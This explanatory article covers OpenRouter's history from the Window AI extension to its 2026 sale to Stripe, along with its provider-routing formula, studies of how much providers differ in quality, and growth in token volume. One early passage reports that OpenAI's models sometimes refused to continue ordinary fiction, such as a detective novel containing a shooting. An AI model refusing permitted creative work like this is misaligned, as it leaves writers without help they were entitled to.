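# OpenRouter: its founding by Alex Atallah and its growth as a marketplace for AI models

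## From a browser extension to OpenRouter: the launch in 2023

OpenRouter is a New York company that sells software developers access to AI models that other companies make and run. A developer who connects a program to OpenRouter once can use any model on its list and pay a single bill. In *OpenRouter*, Marks (2026) counted more than 500 models and 80 suppliers on the service in August 2026. Alex Atallah and Louis Vichy launched it in May 2023, and the payments company Stripe announced an agreement to buy it in August 2026.

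A program that handles customer emails might use OpenRouter to summarize one of them. It sends the email and the name of a model, say Llama 4 Maverick, through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenRouter checks that the account is valid and forwards the text to a company that runs the model on its machines. The model then produces the summary. Engineers call this step inference, to distinguish it from training the model, which happens earlier and is far more expensive.

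A model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words and average around four characters in English. The program sends the email as prompt tokens, and OpenRouter relays the summary back as completion tokens as they arrive. The customer pays for both kinds of tokens from what Real Python describes as a prepaid credit balance that covers every model on the list.

Models split text into tokens in different ways. When it still offered Google's PaLM, OpenRouter warned in its documentation that GPT, Claude and Llama used tokens of several characters, while PaLM treated each character as a token. A 2,000-character email would be about 500 tokens for GPT, Claude or Llama and 2,000 for PaLM, so a low price per token did not guarantee a cheap summary.

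Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick, so Meta is the model author. The provider is the company whose machines produced the summary, and it may have had no part in the training. The author and provider can be different companies because Meta published the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model, and Vichy told Effect's software podcast (2025) that more than ten providers were running Maverick. If a model is closed, its author decides who may run it.

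### Atallah's question

Atallah had already built one marketplace, OpenSea, which he founded with Devin Finzer around the start of 2018. OpenSea is a site for trading NFTs, which are records on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) of who owns a particular item, often a picture. Each NFT project described its items in its own way, and early buyers had nowhere to trade them. OpenSea worked out a common format and put the items on one site. On the podcast Limitless, Atallah said AI was similar, with many suppliers whose interfaces and features differ slightly and a company in the middle that organises them.

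Atallah was OpenSea's chief technology officer until January 2022, when the company gave the post to Nadav Hollander and moved Atallah to outside-facing work on the wider NFT business (OpenSea, 2022). On 1 July he tweeted that he would step away the following month, and CryptoPotato reprinted the tweet. Marks dates his departure to August, as Atallah did on the podcast, but the announcement is better evidence than later memory. The Block's *OpenSea co-founder Alex Atallah to leave company, remain on board* gives 30 July as his last day, which makes August his first month off.

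Marks connects Atallah's departure to the collapse of the NFT market, where monthly trading on OpenSea fell from $5 billion in January 2022 to $255 million that November. Atallah himself said he wanted to build something from nothing again. He told colleagues he would rest for a month and then go back to crypto.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The main source for what Atallah did next is a conference talk from more than two years later, *Fun stories from building OpenRouter and where all this is going* (2025), which the organisers also published in an annotated version, AI Engineer's *Building OpenRouter* (2025). A founder's retrospective tends to make the path look straighter than it was, and some of Atallah's dates are wrong. On Limitless, for example, Atallah put the release of Meta's LLaMA in January 2023, when it was February. Still, the main steps match the surviving records from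 2023.

Atallah remembers asking whether inference would be a winner-take-all market. OpenAI was far ahead, inference looked as if it might become the largest market in software, and everybody seemed to assume that one company would end up with it. The answer mattered to anyone thinking of building something between applications and models, because nobody would need help choosing a supplier if only one was worth using.

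The first evidence against the assumption of a single winner came in January 2023, when Atallah noticed people looking for alternatives to OpenAI because they could not tell what it would allow. He gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective comes across a murder by shooting in chapter four. The model sometimes refuses to continue, or the author is left wondering whether continuing would break the terms of service. People who used models for role-play ran into the same uncertainty more often. A better model from OpenAI would not have helped these customers, because their problem was its policy. But three or four suppliers with different rules would have met their needs, so their complaints were only a reason to doubt that one supplier would win.

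### LLaMA, Alpaca and the case for a catalogue

Open-weight models already existed in early 2023, but hardly anyone used them. When Atallah asked the conference audience who had tried BLOOM, one of the first large open-weight models, about ten people raised their hands. About five had tried Facebook's OPT. LLaMA, which Meta released in February, drew far more attention. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most benchmarks. A model of that size could in principle run on a laptop, but it was hard to set up. It was also a text-completion model, so it continued whatever text it received and was poor at conversation.

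In March a group at Stanford fixed the conversation problem cheaply. They had one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, text-davinci-003, write a large set of example instructions and answers. Then they fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, by training it a little further on those examples. They called the result Alpaca. According to AI Engineer, generating the examples cost under $500 and the fine-tuning cost under $100.

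Atallah calls this the greatest moment for what he terms the long tail of language models. For $600, Alpaca had picked up both a manner of answering and some knowledge from the larger model, so a developer did not need a $10 million training budget to have their own model. A company with unusual data could also fine-tune a model on it and charge for access without handing over the data. Because there would be a commercial reason to make such models, Atallah expected tens of thousands of them, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

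Publishing all those models would not make them usable, because someone who downloads Alpaca, for example, gets seven billion parameters and no indication of what the model is good for. Atallah thought there had to be a place on the internet to find models and see who was using them for what, but none existed.

The $600 leaves out the cost of training LLaMA, which Meta had paid, so cheap specialised models depended on large companies continuing to give expensive ones away. Alpaca also had few users; around twelve people at the talk had tried it. But the forecast of a large number of models held up very well. According to Marks, the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone had over 1.4 million by March 2026. OpenRouter, the business that Alpaca inspired, lists only hundreds of models.

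### Window AI

Before building the catalogue, Atallah ran a narrower experiment to see whether people would bring their own model to a website if its developer had not picked one for them. The code repository dates from 18 March 2023, the same month as Alpaca, and the experiment came out in April as Window AI, a free, open-source Chrome extension.

Normally the developer of an AI application opens an account with a company such as OpenAI, builds its model into the application and pays for every request that visitors make. Window AI moved the account and the choice to the visitor. In the project's instructions, of which Ecosyste.ms' *Window* keeps a copy, Atallah laid out how it worked:

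1. The user installs the extension, picks a model and enters the API keys for it. A key is a code that tells a model company whose account to charge. The extension stores keys only on the user's own computer.
2. A web page that needs some text calls a function that the extension has added to the browser, and supplies a prompt.
3. The extension asks the user for permission. If the user refuses, the page gets an error message.
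4. If the user agrees, the extension sends the prompt to the chosen model and returns the answer to the page. The model can belong to a company or run on the user's own machine.
5. The extension keeps a history, so the user can see what each page asked and when.

The page's code does not depend on which model answers. In Atallah's demonstration at the talk, GPT-NeoX, an open model hosted by the company Together, replaced OpenAI's model in a web page without any change to the page's code. The project's site, Window's *Use your own AI models on the web*, included a working chatbot in a single file with no server behind it, and the line "Users, not developers, choose which model to use". Users did choose by default, but according to the instructions, a developer could override their preference by naming a particular model in a request.

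The arrangement also suited developers because they no longer had to pay for their users' requests. A free application that becomes popular can ruin its developer if every request costs money. In 2026, Vichy gave a similar motive for OpenRouter on The Infra Pod, a podcast about infrastructure software, saying it was meant to make AI applications less risky to build by having the end user pay for the model. That description fits Window AI better than what OpenRouter became, which is mostly a service where the developer chooses the model and pays the bill.

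The Window AI extension supported only a few models at first. An early copy of its instructions, still on GitHub, lists GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, one model each from Together and Cohere, and open models such as Alpaca that users could run on their own computers. The Chrome Web Store page for the July 2023 version, *Window AI* (2023), also lists Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2.

The same page shows 4,000 users, which is small for a browser extension. Some of them were probably the role-players Atallah had noticed in January. SillyTavern, a program for chatting with invented characters, advertised Window AI among its connections, with "Claude!" in brackets after the name, in a description that Socket has preserved. Those users seem to have wanted Window AI mainly as a way to reach Claude, and may not have cared about the principle of user choice.

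### Vichy and the first OpenRouter

Atallah had written the extension with Plasmo, a framework that handles much of the routine work of building browser extensions. Vichy was one of Plasmo's two founders, who introduced themselves as Stefan and Louis on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new software. Atallah and Vichy met through GitHub, where both published their code. Vichy recalls that Atallah was already building a "V0" of OpenRouter on Plasmo at the time, which suggests that Vichy regards Window AI as the first version of OpenRouter. Vichy also had a related project, local.ai, a program for running models on a personal computer, and Atallah directed Window AI users to it in his instructions.

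Sources disagree about Vichy's post. Marks gives it as chief technology officer, while Bizety's *OpenRouter and the Rise of AI Model Marketplaces* gives chief operating officer and misspells the surname, so Marks is the safer guide. CapitalG's *Leading OpenRouter’s Series B* (2026), which announced the investment firm's stake that May, lists Chris Clark as a third founder, and RAISE Summit's *Chris Clark* calls him "COO & Co-founder". But Clark joined from the retailer Grove Collaborative in February 2025, according to The Org's *Chris Clark*. Vichy told Effect that only two people worked on OpenRouter until January 2024. Since Clark had no part in the launch, his founder title must reflect his standing in the company.

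OpenRouter opened in May 2023 as, in Atallah's words, "just kind of a collection of all the models", together with data on who was using each one. But in the July store listing for Window AI, Atallah sent people to OpenRouter to discover applications that worked with the extension, "with live usage metrics". So in its first months the site was a directory of applications at least as much as of models. It was soon a working service too. On 21 August the programmer Simon Willison released a plugin that let users of Willison's software run models through OpenRouter without a browser extension (Willison, 2023, *llm-openrouter 0.1*).

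Vichy recalls that OpenRouter turned its usage figures into a public ranking of models within about the first month. The two founders had read claims that small LLaMA models rivalled GPT-3.5, tried the models on their own computers and found them "dumb as hell". They already had records of which models people used, so they decided to publish them. Vichy compares the ranking to a horse race in which customers bet real money on models, and says OpenRouter limits free use so that it doesn't distort the result. The ranking shows which models people keep paying for after trying them, which benchmarks don't measure. It doesn't measure quality directly, because a model can also climb by being cheap or by being the default in one busy application.

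Window AI was still on the Chrome Web Store in January 2024, when a reviewer wrote that it offered little beyond support for OpenRouter and complained that OpenRouter required a positive credit balance even for its free models. The company was still tiny. Vichy wrote the code, Atallah watched the monitoring screens, and their first engineer joined after submitting a fix to one of their open-source projects. An open model on the site typically had one provider, or two with the second as a backup, and OpenRouter did not tell customers who the providers were.

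## How a list of models became a marketplace of suppliers

OpenRouter could leave its providers unnamed in 2023 because customers had hardly any to choose from. That changed as more companies began to host the same open-weight models. In the talk that AI Engineer transcribed, Atallah said the newcomers differed widely in price, speed and features. Some offered tool calling, which lets a model call functions in the customer's program, such as one that looks up an order. Some offered structured outputs, which keep answers to a fixed format, and some offered caching, which reuses work already done on a prompt. Atallah called the result a "heterogeneous monster". OpenRouter responded by putting all of a model's providers in one place, with their prices and graphs of how fast each one actually ran.

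Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had about 23 providers on the site by mid-2025, more than almost any other model. Someone who wants an email summarized does not want to compare 23 providers first, so a list that long is useful only if software chooses one for each request.

Closed models have fewer sellers, but their developers often offer them through more than one cloud company. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available from Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex. Atallah said the services behind closed models couldn't keep up with demand. Pooling these services mainly improved availability, because OpenRouter could send a request to another service when one ran out of capacity, while a customer with an account at only one could not.

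### How OpenRouter picks a provider

Provider routing means choosing which provider serves a request after the customer has named the model. The default procedure, as OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes it, goes like this:

1. OpenRouter looks for providers that can do what the request needs. If the request includes tools, it tries to find providers that support them. If the customer allows an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, it considers only providers that can produce one that long.
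2. It moves any provider that has had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the line.
3. Among the stable providers it takes the cheapest ones and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to 1/price².
4. If that provider fails, it tries the others.

Suppose three providers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9. If all three are stable, the $1 provider gets the first try on about 73% of requests, the $2 provider on 18% and the $3 provider on 8%. The average price comes to about $1.35, compared with $2 for an even split. Now suppose the $2 provider has just had an outage. The split becomes 90% for the $1 provider and 10% for the $3 provider, and the $2 provider gets a request only if both of the others fail. (This assumes that all three count as "lowest-cost candidates", a phrase for which the documentation gives no cutoff.)

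Squaring the price gives expensive providers a strong reason to cut their prices. If the $3 provider in the example halved its price to $1.50, its share would go from 8% to 26% and its revenue would rise by about 60%. The cheapest provider still doesn't get all the requests, which probably helps keep it from being overloaded.

The same formula appears in a copy of OpenRouter's documentation from January 2025, so it has lasted a long time for this industry. But it may no longer be the whole rule. Another page of the documentation, *Auto Exacto*, now describes the default as balancing price against speed and reliability, and requests with tools have followed a different order since March 2026.

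When a provider returns a server error or refuses a request because it is too busy, OpenRouter automatically tries another and does not charge for the failed attempts. This can't help when OpenRouter itself is down, as in August 2025, when a database failure took the whole service offline for about 50 minutes. If a customer cancels an answer halfway, Bedrock, Groq, Google and Mistral may still charge for the rest.

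### What a customer can override

A company whose customer emails are confidential may not want the cheapest stable provider. It can list the providers it wants in order, restrict the request to certain providers or exclude some. It can also ask for the fastest provider instead of the cheapest, or set a price ceiling or a speed target. If no provider charges less than the ceiling, the request fails, but providers that miss the speed target are only ranked lower.

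By default, OpenRouter may send prompts to providers that store them and train on them. Customers concerned about privacy can exclude those providers or allow only providers that keep no prompts. OpenRouter labels each provider's policy according to its "best knowledge", so the labels are much weaker than a guarantee.

Customers can also filter providers by numerical precision. Providers often store a model's parameters in fewer bits than its author did, a practice called quantization. Reducing Llama 3.3 70B from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks it from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, so it needs much less hardware. Quantization can make some answers worse, so customers can choose to accept only, say, 8-bit or 16-bit versions. Some providers don't declare their precision.

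### Letting OpenRouter choose the model

All of this applies once the customer has named a model. Model routing is the separate choice of which model should answer. A customer can handle it by listing models in order, such as Claude first and one of OpenAI's models second. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, the second model takes over if the first is down, is too busy, can't accept a prompt that long, or has moderation that blocks the request.

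OpenRouter's Auto Router chooses a model for each prompt. It was in beta by January 2025, using technology from a company called Not Diamond. In August 2026 OpenRouter replaced this with a method based on what its customers buy. *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* describes the new method. A small classifier first assigns the prompt to one of about 30 kinds of task, such as debugging code or customer support. The router then looks up which models customers spent the most on for that kind of task over the past seven days. The customer's cost tier, from "low" to "max", narrows the list to one price band, and the router takes its first choice and fallbacks from the leading models in that band. In a long conversation, it stays with one model as long as that model remains among the leaders.

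OpenRouter tested the new router against the old one on five benchmarks. At the default setting, the new router scored 85.2% on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge, against 86.6% for the old one, and the run cost $141 instead of $393. On a research benchmark, the new router scored 62.9% against the old one's 43.2% but cost nearly twice as much. On a coding benchmark at the highest setting, the new router scored 60.7% and the old one 2.4%. The old router scored 30.4% on the same benchmark at its cheaper default setting, so the 2.4% looks more like a malfunction than a poor choice of models.

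Like OpenRouter's public ranking, the router uses spending as a guide to which models work well. But spending becomes a less reliable guide if the router's own choices count towards the next week's figures, since popular models will then stay popular partly because the router keeps choosing them.

### How many models and providers

The published counts are rough. Atallah recalled that each open model had one or two providers in 2023, but that doesn't give a total. The closest thing to a count for 2024 is the January 2025 documentation, which lists 43 provider names that a customer could use in a request. Four are second entries for a company already listed (such as "Together 2"), which leaves 39, and some of those may no longer have been active. By mid-2025, Atallah was citing over 400 models and over 60 active providers.

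After that, the published figures no longer rise consistently. *TanStack + OpenRouter Partnership* (Linsley, 2026), written on behalf of a software project that OpenRouter sponsors, listed 300+ models and 60+ providers in March 2026. Marks gives 500+ models and 80+ providers for August 2026. But when OpenRouter (2026) announced the sale to Stripe on 19 August, it gave 400+ models, the same figure Atallah had used a year earlier.

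These numbers don't strictly contradict each other, since a service with 520 models also has more than 400. Companies are slow to update round numbers in their marketing. The list also shrinks at times. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) had to drop three models from a study that summer because they left OpenRouter before the second round of questions. People may also disagree about whether an image model or a free version counts as a separate model. The growth in providers, from about 39 to more than 80 in a year and a half, is easier to believe than any trend in the number of models.

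For someone using a particular model, the total matters less than how many providers offer that model. In October 2026, Parikh found 104 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model) for 14 open models, or about seven per model. OpenRouter reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek's model had 16 providers. The most expensive charged about four times as much as the cheapest, and speeds ranged from 4 to 57 tokens per second.

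### Unnamed test releases

Model authors benefit from being listed because developers who have already paid for credit can try a new model immediately by changing one line of code. A well-known author can also use the site to test a model without revealing who made it.

On 3 April 2025, OpenRouter offered its customers a free, unreleased OpenAI model under the name Quasar Alpha, which it said came from "one of the model labs". According to OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025), this was the first time all customers could try a model before its public release. Quasar Alpha could take in a million tokens and was good for coding. In exchange for access, OpenRouter and the lab logged every prompt and answer.

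Eleven days later, OpenRouter disclosed in *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) that Quasar Alpha and a second anonymous model, Optimus Alpha, were both test versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The finished model went on sale at $2 per million prompt tokens and $8 per million completion tokens. OpenRouter shut off the free versions at once and did not redirect their users to GPT-4.1, so that nobody would start paying by accident.

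OpenAI presumably wanted to learn from real programming work and to get opinions from people who didn't know whose model they were judging. Other companies have since done the same. In February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI put a model on OpenRouter under the name Pony Alpha, and five days later identified it as part of GLM-5. These models are free to use, but users send their prompts to a company whose name they don't know, which makes the models a poor choice for confidential emails.

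### Are the providers interchangeable?

Choosing a provider mainly by price makes sense if they all deliver the same thing. Atallah said in his talk that inference was "a commodity", and that OpenRouter wanted Claude from Bedrock to look exactly like Claude from Vertex. This partly describes the market and is partly a goal that has required a lot of work from OpenRouter's engineers.

Even closed models can behave differently from one provider to another. In *Same model, different provider, different structured output*, Costa described spending several hours on what looked like a badly written prompt for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in a program meant to extract certain fields from text. OpenRouter was spreading the requests over several providers, and one of them consistently missed some fields when earlier answers in the conversation contained lists. Costa advises recording which provider handled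 each request. This is one developer's experience, but it is the sort of fault a customer would blame on the model.

Open-weight models leave more room for error because each provider sets up the model itself. Willison pointed out in August 2025 that even knowing a hosted model's quantization may not be enough to predict how it will perform. Tool calling is especially fragile because the provider has to reproduce exactly the conventions the model learned for it in training.

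OpenRouter acknowledged the problem that October. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) wrote that the company did not believe any provider had deliberately lowered quality, but that hosting models is hard and mistakes happen. Benchmark scores for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b differed a lot between providers six days after its release, and much less by September. OpenRouter had also been checking whether each tool call was in valid form, named a tool the customer had offered and supplied the right kind of information, and providers differed on this far more than the standard benchmarks suggested.

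OpenRouter first offered Exacto, a hand-picked set of providers for tool calling. In March 2026 it made an automatic version the default for requests with tools. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) explains that the system compares each model's providers about every five minutes on speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores. Any provider that is clearly worse than the rest moves to the end of the order, and the others keep their usual price-based order. For two models from Zhipu, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, the share of requests with a faulty tool call fell from around 8% to around 1%. For gpt-oss-120b it fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. OpenRouter was testing its own product on less than two days of traffic, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages. Still, the 8% error rate under the old rule shows how much the price formula missed about quality.

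Oliva blamed the software that extracts tool calls from a model's output and found no measurable harm from quantization alone. If Oliva is right, a customer who insists on 16-bit versions may be paying more without avoiding the main problem.

In September 2026, He, Wen and colleagues published an outside comparison of providers, *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*. They tested six open models through a public aggregator that they do not name, specifying the provider for each request. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine providers got every answer right in a simple classification task. On multi-step maths, the scores of eleven providers ranged from 40% to 75%. Across all the models, more expensive providers were usually faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy.

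This result and OpenRouter's finding that providers converge once a model has been out for a while can both be true, even though Llama 3.3 was nearly two years old. Most providers of an established model are fine, but the exceptions are bad enough to matter. The small tests behind the maths scores exaggerate some gaps, but He and colleagues also ran larger benchmarks, in which many providers were practically equal and a few were far behind. One provider was nearly normal on knowledge questions but badly degraded on multi-step reasoning. In 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task in the smaller tests, the cheapest provider was more than five points less accurate than the best, and a rule based on 1/price² sends the cheapest provider the largest share of the work.

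Providers can also differ in ways other than accuracy. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied AI Ping, another routing service, in late 2025 and found that speed, maximum prompt length and error handling varied more than list prices did. The researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers think they need a router, but they had access to its request logs.

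Parikh ran a more basic check on whether each provider was running the model it claimed. When asked to answer a question like "Name a bird" in one word, each model tends to favor certain answers, and Parikh had recorded these patterns for 94 models. In October 2026, Parikh asked OpenRouter's endpoints for open models 96 such questions, four times each, for $7.20 in total. Of the 96 endpoints that could be scored, 92 matched the model they claimed. One of the other four was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained, including one run by Mistral, which developed the model.

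The fourth was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. It identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three tries. Three test messages came to 20, 43 and 24 prompt tokens, exactly the counts that Gemma's providers bill, while Maverick would have used 15, 40 and 21. When Parikh left the choice of provider to OpenRouter, four of ten requests for Maverick went to this endpoint. Parikh told the provider and OpenRouter on 14 October. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official version, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts the next day, and by 20 October the endpoint was gone from the site.

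A 96% match rate is fairly good evidence that providers rarely substitute a different model. But 22 of the 96 endpoints gave measurably different answers from other providers of the same model, and 18 of those 22 were running the correct model. Settings explain some of the differences. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, 11 of 15 endpoints reasoned before nearly every answer and three never did.

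OpenRouter usually answers complaints about a provider by saying that the customer can choose another. That works, but the customer gives up some of the reliability that OpenRouter offers. If a provider is unavailable 1% of the time and the customer has turned off fallbacks, 1% of requests fail. With a fallback provider that fails independently at the same rate, only 0.01% would fail. OpenRouter warns in its documentation that restricting providers can significantly reduce the options for recovery. A short list of providers that the customer has tested is a sensible compromise, but it needs retesting because the cheapest acceptable provider changed within 13 days in 4 of the 17 cases that He and colleagues could compare.

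He and colleagues also built a router that does the testing itself. It starts with a trusted, expensive provider, tries cheaper ones on questions with known answers, and moves the real traffic to a cheaper one only after it has done well enough. In a 36-hour trial with Llama 3.3 70B, the router moved from a provider charging $1.04 per million tokens to one charging $0.21. It got 88% of the answers right and cut the total cost, including the tests, by 57%.

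## The rise in token volume, 2024 to 2026

The number of tokens passing through OpenRouter each day rose about 200-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, far faster than the number of providers. OpenRouter, its investors and outsiders who copy its public pages have published totals by day, week, month or year, so comparing them requires converting them to the same period.

The earliest usable figure comes from an investor, Menlo Ventures. Its *Investing in OpenRouter, the One API for All AI* (2025) announced the firm's stake that June and reported tenfold growth over the past year, from about 10 trillion tokens a year to over 100 trillion. Nobody seems to have published a comparable number for early 2024. Investors announcing a deal tend to pick flattering numbers, but Fradkin (2025), an economist at Boston University, independently got a similar total in *Demand for LLMs* by copying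 the daily token counts from OpenRouter's pages for 296 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025.

The best totals for 2026 come from OpenRouter's monthly data. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports an October total of 790 trillion tokens, up 37% from September and nearly 25 times January's. OpenRouter's own data page gives the same 37% increase in a headline. These figures imply totals of about 577 trillion for September and 32 trillion for January.

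Two company statements give figures for the months in between. In June, Chris Clark, the chief operating officer, expected 28 trillion tokens in a single week (SaaStr's profile of Clark, *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*). In August, the announcement of the sale to Stripe put the volume at more than 10 trillion tokens a day. In the week to 7 December, the top ten models in OpenRouter's public *LLM Rankings* handled 147 trillion tokens.

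| Date | Tokens per day | Published as | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | about 27 billion | about 10 trillion a year | Menlo Ventures |
| 11 January 2025 | about 50 billion | daily count | Fradkin |
| 11 April 2025 | over 250 billion | daily count | Fradkin |
| June 2025 | over 274 billion | over 100 trillion a year | Menlo Ventures |
| January 2026 | about 1 trillion | about 1/25 of October's total | EconoTimes |
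| June 2026 | about 4 trillion | 28 trillion a week | *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage* |
| 19 August 2026 | over 10 trillion | daily count | OpenRouter |
| September 2026 | about 19 trillion | October's total, less the 37% rise | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | about 25 trillion | 790 trillion a month | EconoTimes |
| Early December 2026 | at least 21 trillion | 147 trillion a week, top ten models only | OpenRouter |

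Daily volume rose about 20-fold from January 2025 to January 2026, doubling roughly every 2.8 months. It then rose 25-fold from January to October 2026, doubling every 1.9 months, a pace that would multiply volume by about 73 over a full year. In the August announcement, OpenRouter said inference volume had grown "at least 10x" every year since the company's founding, which requires doubling every 3.6 months. Growth appears to have exceeded that rate in 2025 and 2026 and roughly matched it the year before.

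These rates depend a lot on the dates chosen, because growth came in jumps. Volume rose fivefold in the three months Fradkin measured and then barely moved until June. It also seems to have nearly doubled between mid-August and September 2026, although the company's round figure of "over 10 trillion" may already have been out of date when it used it.

### More users, and far more tokens per user

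Menlo Ventures counted over 2.5 million developers on the service in June 2025, and OpenRouter gave over 10 million developers and companies in August 2026. So the number of users about quadrupled while daily tokens rose about 36-fold. Tokens per user went from roughly 110,000 a day to a million, or about four million characters of English. No one reads or types that much in a day. (Both counts probably include many people who signed up and never came back.)

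Coding tools were an early source of this heavy use. Fradkin found that in the week before 11 April 2025, Cline accounted for 315 billion tokens and Roo Code for 232 billion, together roughly 30% of all traffic. In both programs, a model reads and edits a programmer's files. The largest role-play applications, Shapes Inc and SillyTavern, accounted for under 40 billion each. Prompts were already far longer than answers, with about 13 prompt tokens for every completion token.

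Agents pushed that ratio much higher. An agent is a program that works towards a goal by calling a model repeatedly, often using tools between calls, and it usually sends the model everything so far at each step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000, the model receives 10,000 tokens at the first step and 11,000 at the second. After 30 steps it has received 735,000 prompt tokens, of which only 39,000 were new. A 60-step task takes 2.37 million, more than three times as many.

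OpenRouter counts repeated prompt tokens every time they are sent, even though providers can cache them and charge less for them. According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), cached prompt tokens made up just under 90% of agents' tokens that September, while the models' output, including reasoning, made up only around 1%. When people used a model directly, output made up about 12% of tokens.

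Each month, OpenRouter labels every API key as agentic, human or mixed, based on signals such as how often the key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. Agentic keys first used more tokens than human keys on 6 February 2026. By 10 August, agents' use had grown 14-fold, from about 0.51 trillion tokens to 7.3 trillion, while human use had grown 2.8-fold to 1.4 trillion, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026). In October, agentic keys accounted for 76% of all tokens, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes.

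The labels are guesses from behaviour, and some must be wrong, but it would take an enormous number of errors to turn 8% into 76%. A few busy agents can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting, because every step resends the whole history, so the figure doesn't show that most customers run agents. Human use also grew, at a pace over those six months that would multiply it seven to eight times in a year.

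### Cheap models and the 100-trillion-token study

Some of the growth came with particular models. Atallah said in his 2025 conference talk that Google's Gemini had risen from 2–3% of tokens to about 35% in a year. Fradkin examined one part of that rise, the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, in February 2025. Its use soon passed that of comparable models, none of which lost traffic at the time. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet later that month, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell. Flash therefore seems to have brought new work to OpenRouter, while the new Claude largely replaced the old one. Fradkin warns that a large application joining OpenRouter in the same weeks could distort such comparisons.

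The most detailed account of 2025 is *State of AI*, in which Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens. Three of the five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at the venture capital firm a16z. They used records of billions of requests, which gave the time, model, provider and token counts, but they had no access to prompts or answers. They took each customer's region from the billing address. Most of the analysis covers 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025.

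To find out what people used the models for, the researchers relied on topic labels that OpenRouter had produced for about 0.25% of prompts and answers. The sample came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. A Google classifier assigned topics based on up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and the researchers grouped these topics into broader categories. Coding and creative role-play were both very popular.

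These categories are less reliable than the token counts. A coding agent's prompt often begins with long, fixed instructions, so the first 1,000 characters may show which tool sent it but little about the task. Customers who share their data for a discount are probably more price-conscious than the rest. The labels only go back to May 2025, so they can't explain the growth earlier that year.

The split between open-weight and closed models doesn't depend on the classifier. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged 13% over the year. DeepSeek's open models handled 14.4 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the next developer's. The researchers concluded that the open-weight share had settled at roughly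 30%.

By mid-2026, the investor Tunguz put the open-weight share at 69.1% in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) shows that Chinese open-weight developers had more than half of the tokens it tracked by April.

Price is the obvious reason. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. The saving matters more for agents because they use so many tokens. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) examined about six weeks of OpenRouter's daily figures, starting in early August, and found that roughly 80% of volume went to models priced under $1 per million prompt tokens, while 3.3% went to models priced at $5 or more.

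In the week to 7 December, a cheap model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handled 77.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, six times as many as the model in second place and more than half of the top ten's total. Its volume had fallen 28% from about 108 trillion the week before, and that drop of 30 trillion was larger than OpenRouter's entire weekly volume in June.

Tencent's Hy4 flash fell 65% in the same week, and the ten models together fell by about a fifth, from about 190 trillion tokens to 147 trillion. Total tokens can be a poor guide to demand for AI because prices differ so much between models. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive model, rose 46% to 9.8 trillion tokens. Codesota estimates that tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If that holds for Opus and the DeepSeek model, Opus brought in more money with an eighth as many tokens. The ninth model on the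 list, a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, brought in no money from its 4.6 trillion tokens.

### Why spending rose less than tokens

Token volume was already growing faster than spending in early 2025. In Fradkin's data, daily spending rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000 while tokens rose fivefold, so the average price of a million tokens fell from about $1.70 to $0.80. Fradkin applied April 2025 prices to the whole period, so the fall came from customers using a cheaper mix of models, not from price cuts.

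The gap between growth in token use and growth in spending was much wider in 2026. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid token use rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The figures come from OpenRouter and exclude free models, internal accounts, resellers and customers who bring their own API keys, so they cover less than the totals in the table above.

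Most of the price drop came after the first quarter. The data vendor YipitData found that the average price on OpenRouter had fallen only about 15% by the end of March. Cheaper models and caching each account for part of the later drop. In OpenRouter's worked example, a million agent tokens on Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $0.51 when 87% are cached. At January's cache rate of about 60%, they would cost about $1.00 (assuming output stayed at 1%). More caching alone could therefore halve an agent's average price.

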